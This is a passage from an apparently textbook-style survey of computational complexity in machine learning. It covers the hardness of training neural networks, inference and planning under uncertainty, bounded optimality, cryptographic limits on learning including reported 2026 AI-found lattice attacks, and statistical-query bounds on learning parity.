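| 2 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 1.86 | 1.50 |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 |

Both methods discard keys with scores far below the highest, because they contribute almost nothing. A key scoring 30 lower has about 10⁻¹³ of the top key's weight, so a million such keys together contribute only about one ten-millionth as much as the top key. The methods then use geometry to handle the remaining keys in groups. Beating Huang and Chen's exponents for d of 4 or more would also improve on the best known methods for finding the key with the highest score, a long-standing geometric problem. Under the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, the exponent returns to 2 as soon as d grows with n, however slowly.

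Language models commonly use vectors of 64 or 128 numbers. At 128, the new exponent would cut the running time on a million tokens by a factor of about 1.5, and the constants hidden in the bound, which depend on d, could easily cancel that gain. The lower bounds are just as uninformative about a particular length, because they would permit a method a thousand times faster than today's at every length, as long as its running time still grew like n².

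## NP-hard problems inside training, inference and planning

A faster way to compute attention would let a network run faster, but the network must first be trained. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, and so are several problems an agent faces when it reasons and plans with what it has learned. The refutation of ETH did not change this, because the new algorithms for satisfiability still take far more than polynomial time.

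### Training as a yes-or-no question

Complexity theorists define the training problem as deciding whether a given architecture (a fixed arrangement of units and connections) has weights that bring the total loss on a given set of labelled examples down to a target error γ or below. Finding the best weights is at least as hard as this decision, because anyone who has them can compute their loss and compare it with γ.

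In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that the problem is NP-complete, even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right. His networks had irregular connections and grew with the number of inputs, so simpler networks might still have been easy to train. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1992) showed that the problem is NP-complete even for a network with n yes-or-no inputs and three units: two hidden units that receive the inputs, and an output unit that receives the hidden units' outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

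The proof starts from set splitting, an NP-complete problem. The task is to divide items into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely on one team. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting 1 and 3 on one team and 2 on the other works.

Blum and Rivest turn this puzzle into training data by giving each item an example labeled 0, with a 1 only in that item's place: 100, 010 and 001. Each group gets an example labeled 1, with 1s in its members' places: 110 and 011. The input 000 is also labeled 1. The weights of the two hidden units then follow from the two teams. One unit outputs 1 if −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ is above −1/2, which fails only for the examples for items 1 and 3. The other outputs 1 if 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ is above −1/2, which fails only for the example for item 2. The output unit computes the AND of the two, so the network classifies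 all six examples correctly.

Weights that fit the data also give a valid split. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 0 on both 100 and 010. It must output 1 on 000, where its sum is zero, so its threshold is negative. The first two weights are each at or below that threshold, so their sum is below it and the unit outputs 0 on 110. The network then misclassifies 110, which has the label 1. The two members of a group of two therefore can't share a team, and the same argument shows that the members of a larger group can't all be on one team. This assumes that the output unit computes AND, and six more examples on three extra inputs rule out every alternative.

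The problem remains NP-complete even when every weight must be +1 or −1. It can remain hard when a continuous activation function replaces the threshold. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved this for one three-unit network in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*. They also observed that training a fixed architecture takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is constant.

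### The existential theory of the reals

A problem is in NP only if a machine can check a proposed solution quickly. For training, the obvious choice of proposed solution is a list of weights, but if the weights can be any real numbers, the list may have no finite written form.

Theorists classify such problems using a larger class, the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. It contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients. For example, x = y = 0 satisfies the statement x² + y² ≤ 1 AND y² ≥ 2x² − 1. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, point out that satisfiability is easy to express in this form, since a clause such as "x₁ OR NOT x₂" becomes "x₁ = 1 OR x₂ = 0". So ∃ℝ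 contains NP. It lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

Even simple systems of equations can have only irrational solutions. For example, X + X = Y and X·Y = 1 together give 2X² = 1, so X is ±1/√2, or about ±0.7071.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ, but only for architectures with a specially chosen pattern of missing connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved the same for networks with every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Their network has two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer, whose units replace negative totals with zero,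 as in most modern networks. The problem is ∃ℝ-complete even when the target error is zero and the data contain only 13 different labels.

Bertschinger and colleagues' reduction encodes equations of the form X + Y = Z and X·Y = 1. One set of data points fixes the shape of the network's output except for a single slope, which represents a variable. A data point where several of these shapes overlap forces their slopes to satisfy X + Y = Z. To encode X·Y = 1, the reduction uses both of the network's outputs, whose graphs must bend along some of the same lines because they share the hidden units. Some of the resulting training sets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, even though the data contain only integers.

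With one output, the problem is in NP. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so the outgoing weight can always be rescaled to +1 or −1. A short certificate then lists this sign for each hidden unit, along with the examples on which the unit's weighted input sum is positive. Given this list, the network's output on each example is a sum of unknown weights times known inputs, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any weights make these sums match the labels. With two outputs, each hidden unit has two outgoing weights. Rescaling can remove only one of them, and the other still multiplies the unknown incoming weights, so the equations contain products of unknowns.

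Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that this explains why people train networks with gradient descent instead of the powerful solvers that exist for NP-complete problems. Their explanation depends on exact arithmetic, which weakens it. If each weight has to be a bfloat16 number, the problem is in NP, because a list of weights is short and a computer can check it by running the network. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their result an indication of practical difficulty. Bertschinger and colleagues know of no proof that training to within a small error, with weights of any precision, is in NP, though they think it may be.

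### Hard with only two inputs

For a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output, the best known exact method goes through all the certificates just described. It takes on the order of 2^k · n^(dk) steps for n examples, or about 10⁶³ steps for two inputs, ten hidden units and 1,000 examples. Its inventors asked in 2018 whether some method could run in polynomial time when d is fixed.

The answer is no if P ≠ NP. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that the problem is NP-hard with two inputs, one output and a target error of zero, if the number of hidden units can grow. Their building block is a straight ridge in the plane, made from four hidden units. At distance t from its centre line, its height is

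max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2),

which is 1 for t = 0, 0.5 for t = 1.5 and 0 for anything beyond 2. Data points force each ridge to run in one of a few permitted directions, and the direction records a choice, such as which variable in a clause is true.

Other results fix the number of hidden units and let the number of inputs, d, grow. They use parameterized complexity, which studies whether a problem can be solved in time f(d) · n^c, where n is the number of training examples and the exponent c stays the same as d grows. Problems that can be solved this way form the class FPT, and W[1]-hard problems probably can't be. The standard example of a W[1]-hard problem is finding a clique, a set of k points in a network that are all joined to one another. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) proved that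 training is W[1]-hard with respect to d even for one hidden unit, and Froese and Hertrich extended this to training four hidden units to zero error.

The most precise of these bounds is that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, as it does for exhaustive search. It is the only one that assumes ETH.

| Training problem | What the bound rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, one output, many hidden units | polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
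| Two inputs, two outputs, many hidden units | membership in NP | NP ≠ ∃ℝ |
| d inputs, one hidden unit | f(d) · n^c for a fixed c | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| d inputs, one hidden unit | exponents that grow more slowly than d | formerly ETH |

The bound in the last row still has some support. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a replacement for ETH that Szeider has proposed. It assumes that, for k² points arranged in a square grid, finding a clique with one point in each row takes about as long as trying all k^k choices, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This rules out the same fast methods for clique that ETH did, and the training bounds were derived from clique. FPT ≠ W[1] alone would permit a running time of n^√d, which for 1,000 examples and 20 inputs is about 3 × 10¹³ steps instead of 10⁶⁰.

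### Why networks train anyway

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, even though training is NP-hard in the worst case. The two facts are compatible because a worst-case bound doesn't rule out a method that is fast on every data set anyone will ever collect. One common explanation is that the hard training sets encode logic puzzles and real data do not. This difference alone doesn't explain why gradient descent works. A full explanation would have to identify a property of real data and prove that it helps.

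Bertschinger and colleagues cite a 2020 method that learns certain networks efficiently when the inputs are normally distributed and the target function is not too steep. Limiting steepness is not enough by itself, because networks that are not too steep can still fit the hard training sets that Bertschinger and colleagues construct. Nor is it enough for the inputs to be random, since gradient descent fails to learn parity on uniformly random bits.

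Accepting an approximate minimum does not always avoid NP-hardness. Froese and Hertrich note that hardness at zero error rules out any guarantee of coming within a fixed factor of the best loss, since any multiple of zero is zero. That argument does not rule out a guarantee of coming within, say, 0.01 of the best loss, but Judd's two-thirds result and later work by Surbhi Goel and colleagues show that some of these looser guarantees are NP-hard too.

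How much it helps to accept an approximate solution depends on the problem. In set splitting with groups of four, assigning each item to one of two teams by a coin flip splits seven eighths of the groups on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing a noticeably larger fraction is NP-hard, even when a perfect split exists.

The most direct reply concerns the size of the network. If a network has at least as many hidden units as there are examples, fitting the data exactly is easy. Take one input and the points (1, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 1). The function

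2 + 3·max(0, x − 1) − 5·max(0, x − 2)

passes through all three, and a program can write it down by sorting the points and computing the slopes between them. With more inputs, it can first combine them into a single number that differs from example to example. The hardness proofs therefore have to assume fewer hidden units than examples.

Experiments suggest that extra units help gradient descent as well. In 2014 Roi Livni and colleagues generated data with a small network and trained new networks on it. Networks of the same size learned slowly, and larger ones learned much faster. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with random labels and reached almost perfect accuracy on the training set. No classifier can predict random labels for new pictures, so the experiment also shows that a perfect fit to the training set is weak evidence of learning.

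This reply does not cover large language models, because their weights can store only a small part of their training text. Their training cannot have succeeded by fitting every token exactly, so the explanation of its success must involve regularities in the text and a tolerance for some loss.

Finally, the engineer can choose another form of output, as the bank could with its three-profile rules. Blum and Rivest give the example of a three-unit network whose output unit computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one hidden unit outputs 1. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But XOR is 1 when the two hidden units' weighted sums lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, so subtracting each threshold from its sum and multiplying the two differences gives a negative number. Multiplied out, that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of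 inputs. A single unit that receives those pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore compute the same function, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs there are 5,050 pairwise products, counting squares. The richer form needs more examples, and for some functions, such as a good cipher, no choice of output form helps.

Together, these replies show that the theorems do not rule out what engineers do in practice. But none of the replies guarantees that gradient descent will succeed on a new data set, so engineers still have to test it.

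### Inference in Bayesian networks

An agent also has to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, and a Bayesian network is a standard way to represent what it knows. Each variable in the network has parents, the few variables that directly influence it, and a table of its probabilities for each combination of their values. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given observed values of others.

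Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. The three-clause formula from earlier sections shows why. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coin flips. For each clause, add a variable that is true exactly when the clause is true, then add a final variable that is true exactly when all three clauses are true. Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the final variable is true with probability 5/8. When the same construction is applied to any formula, the final variable has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

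A rough answer is easy in this case, because flipping the coins 10,000 times usually gives the probability to within 0.01. Approximation becomes hard when the probability depends on an observation. The example can be extended with a switch, set by one more coin flip, and an alarm that goes off if the switch is on and the formula is satisfied, or if the switch is off and every x is true. If s assignments satisfy the formula, then once the alarm has gone off, the probability that the switch is on is s/(s + 1), which is 5/6 here. This probability is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 1/2 for a satisfiable one, so an estimate with an error below 1/4 decides satisfiability. Simulation stops working because, with 100 variables and few satisfying assignments, the alarm almost never goes off. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any error below 1/2 is NP-hard.

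Inference is tractable when the network's structure is simple enough. If its n yes-or-no variables can be arranged in a tree of overlapping clusters, each with at most w variables, inference takes on the order of n · 2^w steps. For 1,000 variables, that is about a million steps with clusters of ten, but about 10³³ with clusters of 100.

Learning which variables influence which is also hard. There are 25 possible networks on three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. In 1996 David Chickering proved that finding the network with the best score on the data is NP-hard if a variable can have two parents. If each variable has at most one parent, a method from 1968 finds the best network quickly. It measures how strongly each pair of variables is related, then links the pairs from strongest to weakest, skipping any link that would close a loop. For 1,000 variables, it measures only 499,500 pairs.

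### Planning when the agent cannot see everything

Suppose one of two pumps, A or B, is faulty, and a repair robot initially assigns each a 50% probability of being the faulty one. At each step the robot can run a test, which has a reward of −1 and identifies the faulty pump correctly 85% of the time, or replace a pump, which ends the job. The reward is 10 for replacing the faulty pump and −100 for replacing the good one.

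Replacing a pump without testing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average, and replacing one after a single test is worth −7.5. With three steps available, the best plan is worth about 2.7. It is to test twice, replace the indicated pump if the results agree, and otherwise test again.

A plan has to specify an action for every possible series of results. With one step left, there are three plans. With T steps, two plans replace a pump immediately, and the others start with a test and continue with some shorter plan for each of the two results. The number of plans is therefore

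P(T) = 2 + P(T − 1)²,

which gives 3, 11, 123, 15,131 and 228,947,163 for one to five steps. For ten steps it is about 3 × 10²⁶⁷.

The number of plans does not by itself make the problem hard. The robot's belief should depend only on how many more tests have pointed to A than to B. Over ten steps, there are only 55 possible combinations of this difference and the step number. A program can work backwards from the last step and pick the best of three actions for each combination. An agent that always sees the full state of its world can plan similarly, in time polynomial in the number of states.

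In general, though, different histories leave an agent with different beliefs, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. The problem lies in PSPACE because a program can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time and store only the current branch. If P ≠ PSPACE, a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves it.

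When there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no program can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Nor can a program always approximate the best probability of success, even roughly. Undecidability matters less if the agent discounts the future. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and counts for 5% less with every step of delay. All rewards after step 149 are worth less than 0.01 in total, so a program can get within 0.01 of the best value by planning 149 steps ahead. It still cannot always decide whether the best value exceeds an exact threshold.

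Planning is even harder for several cooperating agents if each sees only its own observations. Two repair robots with five steps each have about 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs of plans. Working backwards no longer helps in the same way, because the best action for one robot depends on what the other would do after every result it might have seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time method, so this one has none either, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. If the robots can share all their observations without penalty, they can plan as a single agent.

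### What agents do instead

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) lists planning, causal inference and partial observation among the sources of intractability for a machine that tries to act morally, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Given the usual hypotheses, this follows if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible situation within a reasonable time, and it then applies equally to people. We can infer little from it about how good a machine's decisions can be in the situations it actually meets. Stenseke also discusses the trade-off between optimal and efficient decisions.

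Stenseke's introductory example shows how structure can make a search easier. A salad bar with 30 ingredients offers 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and judging them all at one per second would take 34 years. If the taste of each combination is arbitrary, every salad must be checked, because any one skipped might be the best. But if each ingredient contributes its own fixed amount to the taste, 30 checks are enough. Real tastes and most real planning problems lie between these extremes. An agent can therefore look for structure that makes its own problem easier than the general one, such as a compact summary of past observations like the repair robot's.

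Another approach is to search only a small part of the tree, guided by a trained network. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) ran only 1,600 simulations per move. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to play each line to the end. Solving some versions of Go provably takes exponential time as the board grows, but on the standard board AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The method does not guarantee good moves in every position. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, another superhuman program of this kind, by steering it into positions that it misjudged.

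Some approximations have guarantees, and whether one exists depends on details of the problem. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. Schaefer and colleagues note that for cities in the plane, nobody knows whether this problem is in NP, because comparing two tours means comparing sums of square roots. Yet polynomial-time methods for this version have been able to come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour since 1996. If the distances between cities can be arbitrary numbers, coming within any fixed factor is NP-hard. So the complexity class of the exact problem doesn't reliably predict how well an agent can do with an approximate solution.

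### Bounded optimality

An agent that cannot always find the best action needs to be judged by a different standard. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the agent's program instead of its individual actions. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and a class of environments with stated probabilities if no other program that fits on the machine earns a higher average score in those environments. The score includes any losses that occur while the program is still computing.

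Suppose a machine loses 5 points for every second a pump leaks, and it can run three programs. A fixed rule answers at once and earns 60 points before leak losses. A planner that looks three steps ahead takes one second and earns 80. An exact planner takes an hour and earns 100. After leak losses, the scores are 60, 75 and −17,900, so the three-step planner is the best choice, even though its decisions are sometimes worse than the exact planner's.

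At least one bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. The definition also avoids a regress. If an agent had to work out how long to think before every decision, that would take time too. Here the designer settles the matter in advance by choosing the program. Since V is an average over stated environments, a few contrived hard cases have little effect on it.

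Exact bounded optimality is fragile because saving a single instruction might produce a better program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine.

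Some planners give better answers the longer they run but must know their time limit in advance. If the deadline is unknown, a program can run such a planner with a limit of one second, then two, then four and so on, and keep the latest answer. Whenever the deadline comes after the first run, the last finished run had at least a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as a planner on the original machine that knew the deadline from the start.

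In general, finding a bounded-optimal program is far harder than running one. There are 2^1,000,000 possible programs of a million bits, and testing each in every environment is infeasible. Training a network can be seen as a rough version of this search. It covers only the programs that one architecture can represent, each with a fixed amount of computation per pass, and uses gradient descent to look for one that scores well on average. Researchers usually don't know how close the result is to the best program for the machine.

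## Functions that are easy to compute but hard to learn

A learner can sometimes avoid an NP-hard search by choosing a richer form of output, as the bank did with its three profiles. For other functions, no form of output helps, because any program that could predict them could also break a cipher.

### Why no efficient learner can predict a good cipher

A pseudorandom function is quick to compute for anyone who has its secret key. Without the key, no polynomial-time program can distinguish the function from one whose outputs were chosen at random, even if the program can choose inputs and get their outputs.

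Suppose a learner could predict such a function, with one-bit outputs, on 60% of new inputs. An attacker facing a box that contains either the function or a table of coin flips could then

1. ask the box for its outputs on random inputs and give these examples to the learner;
2. test the learner's rule on 1,000 new random inputs;
3. conclude that the box contains the pseudorandom function if the rule is right more than 550 times.

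The rule will be right about 600 times if the box contains the pseudorandom function. If it contains coin flips, the examples give no information about new inputs, and the rule will be right about 500 times. The standard deviation is about 16 in both cases, so the attacker is wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts. Such an attacker contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such learner exists.

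The attacker only needs to be able to run the rule quickly, so the argument covers learners that output neural networks or any other form of rule. It also covers learners that choose their own experiments, since the attacker may choose inputs too.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces results of this kind to Valiant's 1984 paper and to Michael Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). Kearns and Valiant showed that even quite simple functions can be unlearnable. One of their arguments uses the RSA cipher, which turns a message x into the remainder of x^e after division by N. Both e and N are public, but decryption needs a secret number d. With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 8 becomes 17, and d = 7 is used to recover it.

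The function to learn takes an encrypted number and outputs the last bit of the original message. For 17, which is the encrypted form of 8, it outputs 0 because 8 is even. Anyone can produce examples by encrypting their own messages, so a successful learner could read the last bit of a stranger's message using only public information. Cryptographers had already proved that this is as hard as breaking RSA completely.

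To make the function simpler, Kearns and Valiant added the repeated squares of the encrypted number to the input. For 17 these are 17, 25 and 31, taken as remainders. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption only has to multiply these three numbers, and 17 × 25 × 31 leaves the remainder 8. A circuit of depth proportional to log n can do such a multiplication. Therefore, if RSA is secure, no efficient learner exists for Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata.

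In 2012 Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen built pseudorandom functions in TC0. A padded transformer with log n precision can therefore compute them, but no efficient method can learn them from examples if the cryptographic assumption behind them holds.

### Noisy parity and noisy equations

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so theorists now prefer other assumptions. One is that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The learner sees random bit strings, each labeled with the parity of a secret subset of its bits, but each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can recover a randomly chosen subset with constant probability once the inputs are long enough.

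Gaussian elimination fails here because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of j labels is right with probability

1/2 + 0.8^j / 2,

which is 82% for two labels and 55% for ten. With 1,000-bit inputs, a typical answer combines about 500 equations, and its chance of being right exceeds one half by less than 10⁻⁴⁸.

In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that combines fewer equations. It looks for pairs of examples that match on about their first 200 bits and adds them, which cancels those bits. After five rounds, each remaining equation is the sum of only 32 originals and involves a single secret bit. Each of these equations is right with probability 0.5004, so a majority vote among about 15 million of them gives the bit. But finding enough matches takes on the order of 2²⁰⁰ examples. As *Verifiable quantum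 advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes, this method is subexponential, but it is still far from polynomial. Shiu's *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (2026) says that the security of two encryption schemes, HQC and Classic McEliece, depends on LPN, and that the best classical attacks take exponential time at the sizes of interest.

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces the bits with whole numbers modulo q and the flipped labels with small errors. If q = 97 and the secret is (3, 5), the input (10, 20) gives 10·3 + 20·5 = 130, which is 33 modulo 97, so with an error of 1 the label is 34. The variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE save space by reusing each random list in rotated form. For example, (a, b, c, d) is reused as (−d, a, b, c). The encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA are based on Module-LWE.

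### What the attacks of 2026 changed

AI systems found several attacks on cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported one on HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in use, and another on a reduced version of the AES cipher. The AES attack does not break the full cipher.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an internal Claude model had found for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n), only slightly more than polynomial, where n is the length of each rotated list and the number of lists is fixed. Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does.

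With n = 256 and every hidden constant equal to 1, n^(log₂ n) would be 2⁶⁴. The real constants are so large that CIRG estimates the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack's advantage also appears as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and gain security by using more lists. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

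Anthropic found no faster quantum or classical attack on generic LWE, and no faster classical attack on the structured versions in common use. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the three papers that accompanied the attack support the security of lattice-based systems, the family that includes LWE.

The refutation of ETH has had a smaller effect. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written mostly by ChatGPT, uses it to attack LWE on an ordinary computer in slightly less than exponential time when the secret consists of bits and the errors are small. The derivation extends to generic LWE under further conditions. The refutation may not help attacks on other ciphers. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm doesn't speed up subset sum or the travelling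 salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For the same reason, it wouldn't speed up an attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key if the cipher's formula has thousands of variables.

None of this produces an efficient learner. The claim that no polynomial-time learner exists requires only a problem that takes more than polynomial time, so an attack that runs in just under exponential time does not refute it. A quantum attack does not help a learner that runs on an ordinary computer. The results do change bounds that gave an exponential running time. Brunner and colleagues describe a replacement for ETH that Xiaoyu Li proposed in a paper on learning theory. Under this replacement, satisfiability for formulas of length L takes more than 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The hypothesis is still open for c of at least 1/2.

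AI also contributed to a faster algorithm for a variant of noisy parity in which each equation involves only k of the n secret bits. In *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, Bangachev (2026) used AI to find a connection to a 2009 paper, and this connection led to the new algorithm. Ignoring constants, with k = 3, n = 10,000 and one label in 1,000 wrong, earlier methods needed about a million equations to tell the equations' labels from random ones, and the new algorithm needs about 100,000.

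### Learning from averages alone

Gaussian elimination can learn noiseless parity efficiently, which sets parity apart from a cipher, but ordinary networks fail to learn it. The statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, explains why. In this model the learner receives averages instead of individual examples. It chooses a quantity that depends on an input and its label, such as whether the label equals bit 7 of the input, and gets the average over all inputs, accurate to within a tolerance τ. A program can answer such a query by averaging over about 1/τ² random examples.

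Gradient descent fits this description fairly well, because each slope of the loss is an average over examples.

For three-bit inputs, the labels given by the secret subsets {1, 3} and {1, 2} agree on 000, 100, 011 and 111 and disagree on the other four inputs. The labels for any two different subsets agree on exactly half the inputs, so their correlation is zero. A guess with one wrong position therefore matches the labels no better than a completely wrong guess.

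Now suppose that a network contains a unit that computes g = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), and that its output includes w·g for some weight w. Write the label y as +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. With squared error, the secret affects the slope for w only through the average of y·g:

| Secret subset | Average of y·g |
|---|---|
| empty | 5/8 |
| any one position | −3/8 |
| any two positions | 1/8 |
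| all three positions | 1/8 |

The squares of these averages over all eight subsets add up to 7/8, which is also the average of g². Servedio explains that the two are equal for any g because the parity functions form an orthonormal basis. The sum is split among 2ⁿ subsets, so the average share gets smaller as n grows.

If the average of g² is at most 1, no more than 1/τ² subsets can have a correlation above τ. Zero is an acceptable answer to the query for all the others. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million subsets. There are about 10³⁰ subsets of 100 positions, so a learner would need about 10²⁴ queries. The same count applies to queries of any form, because each one is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part multiplied by the label.

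At 30 bits, the typical correlation is at most 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. An average over 1,000 examples has an error of about 0.03, which is a thousand times larger. This is why the networks that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained on parities of about that length failed to learn them.

Many other functions correlate with single bits. The majority vote of three secret bits has a correlation of 1/2 with each of them and zero with every other bit, so a few hundred examples are usually enough to find them. Servedio describes a 1993 generalization by Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan. On uniformly random inputs, a learner can learn any function in AC0 in slightly more than polynomial time by estimating correlations with small subsets of the bits.

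### Ways around the limit

Gaussian elimination learns a 30-bit parity from about 40 examples. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a running time on the order of m·d² for m examples of d bits, or about 36,000 steps here. Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging over them, but it needs the memory that Raz's bound requires.

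A learner that can choose its inputs doesn't need algebra. If it sets only bit 3 to 1, the label shows whether position 3 is in the secret subset, so n such tests, one per position, reveal the whole subset.

Noisy labels restore the limit only in part. A single wrong label can ruin Gaussian elimination, but Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used their method to learn noisy parities confined to the first log n · log log n bits in polynomial time, which no statistical query learner can do.

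Bangachev makes a similar complaint about other lower bounds for restricted learners. One popular technique covers only algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. It predicts that noisy equations with k bits each are hard to solve at any noise level when there are fewer than about n^(k/2) of them. Known algorithms contradict this prediction because they use Gaussian elimination, which no low-degree polynomial can reproduce.

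### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Parity is easier for gradient descent to learn when the secret subset is small. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three secret positions from 50, and the number of ways to choose k positions from n grows roughly as n^k.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several types of network on such sparse parities, and the networks learned them. The error stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly. On small problems, the drop came after n^O(k) steps, close to the lower bound for statistical query learners.

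Barak and colleagues proved that the gradient strengthens the correct positions from the start, by amounts too small to affect the error. The error curve can therefore stay flat and then drop suddenly even though training isn't searching at random for the secret.

The effect appears with just five inputs, each +1 or −1. Suppose the secret positions are 1 and 2, so the label is x₁x₂, and a unit computes max(0, w·x) with five equal positive weights. The part of the first update to weight i that depends on the secret is proportional to the average of x₁x₂·xᵢ over all 32 input combinations, with the product replaced by zero unless the five inputs have a positive sum. For i = 1 the product is x₂, and the average is 3/16. For i = 3 it is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −1/16. The two relevant weights therefore move differently from the other three at the first step, while the network's answers are still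 close to guesses.

This gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) as the number of inputs n grows, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For n = 50, that is 2,500 examples for k = 3 and about 300 million for k = 6. The experiments also show that a flat error curve during training doesn't prove that a network has stopped learning.

Faster algorithms exist for sparse problems, but their running time also grows quickly with k. For functions that depend on any k unknown bits, Servedio gives n^(0.6k) steps as the fastest known running time on uniformly random examples. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is 10¹⁸ steps, whereas an exhaustive search would check about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets. If the learner can choose its inputs, the running time is polynomial in n and 2^k.

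### Batch size and gradient precision

In practice, gradient descent averages over a batch of b examples and rounds the result, so it doesn't receive exact averages over all inputs. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe et al., 2021) proved that the relation between b and the rounding error ρ determines how powerful gradient descent is.

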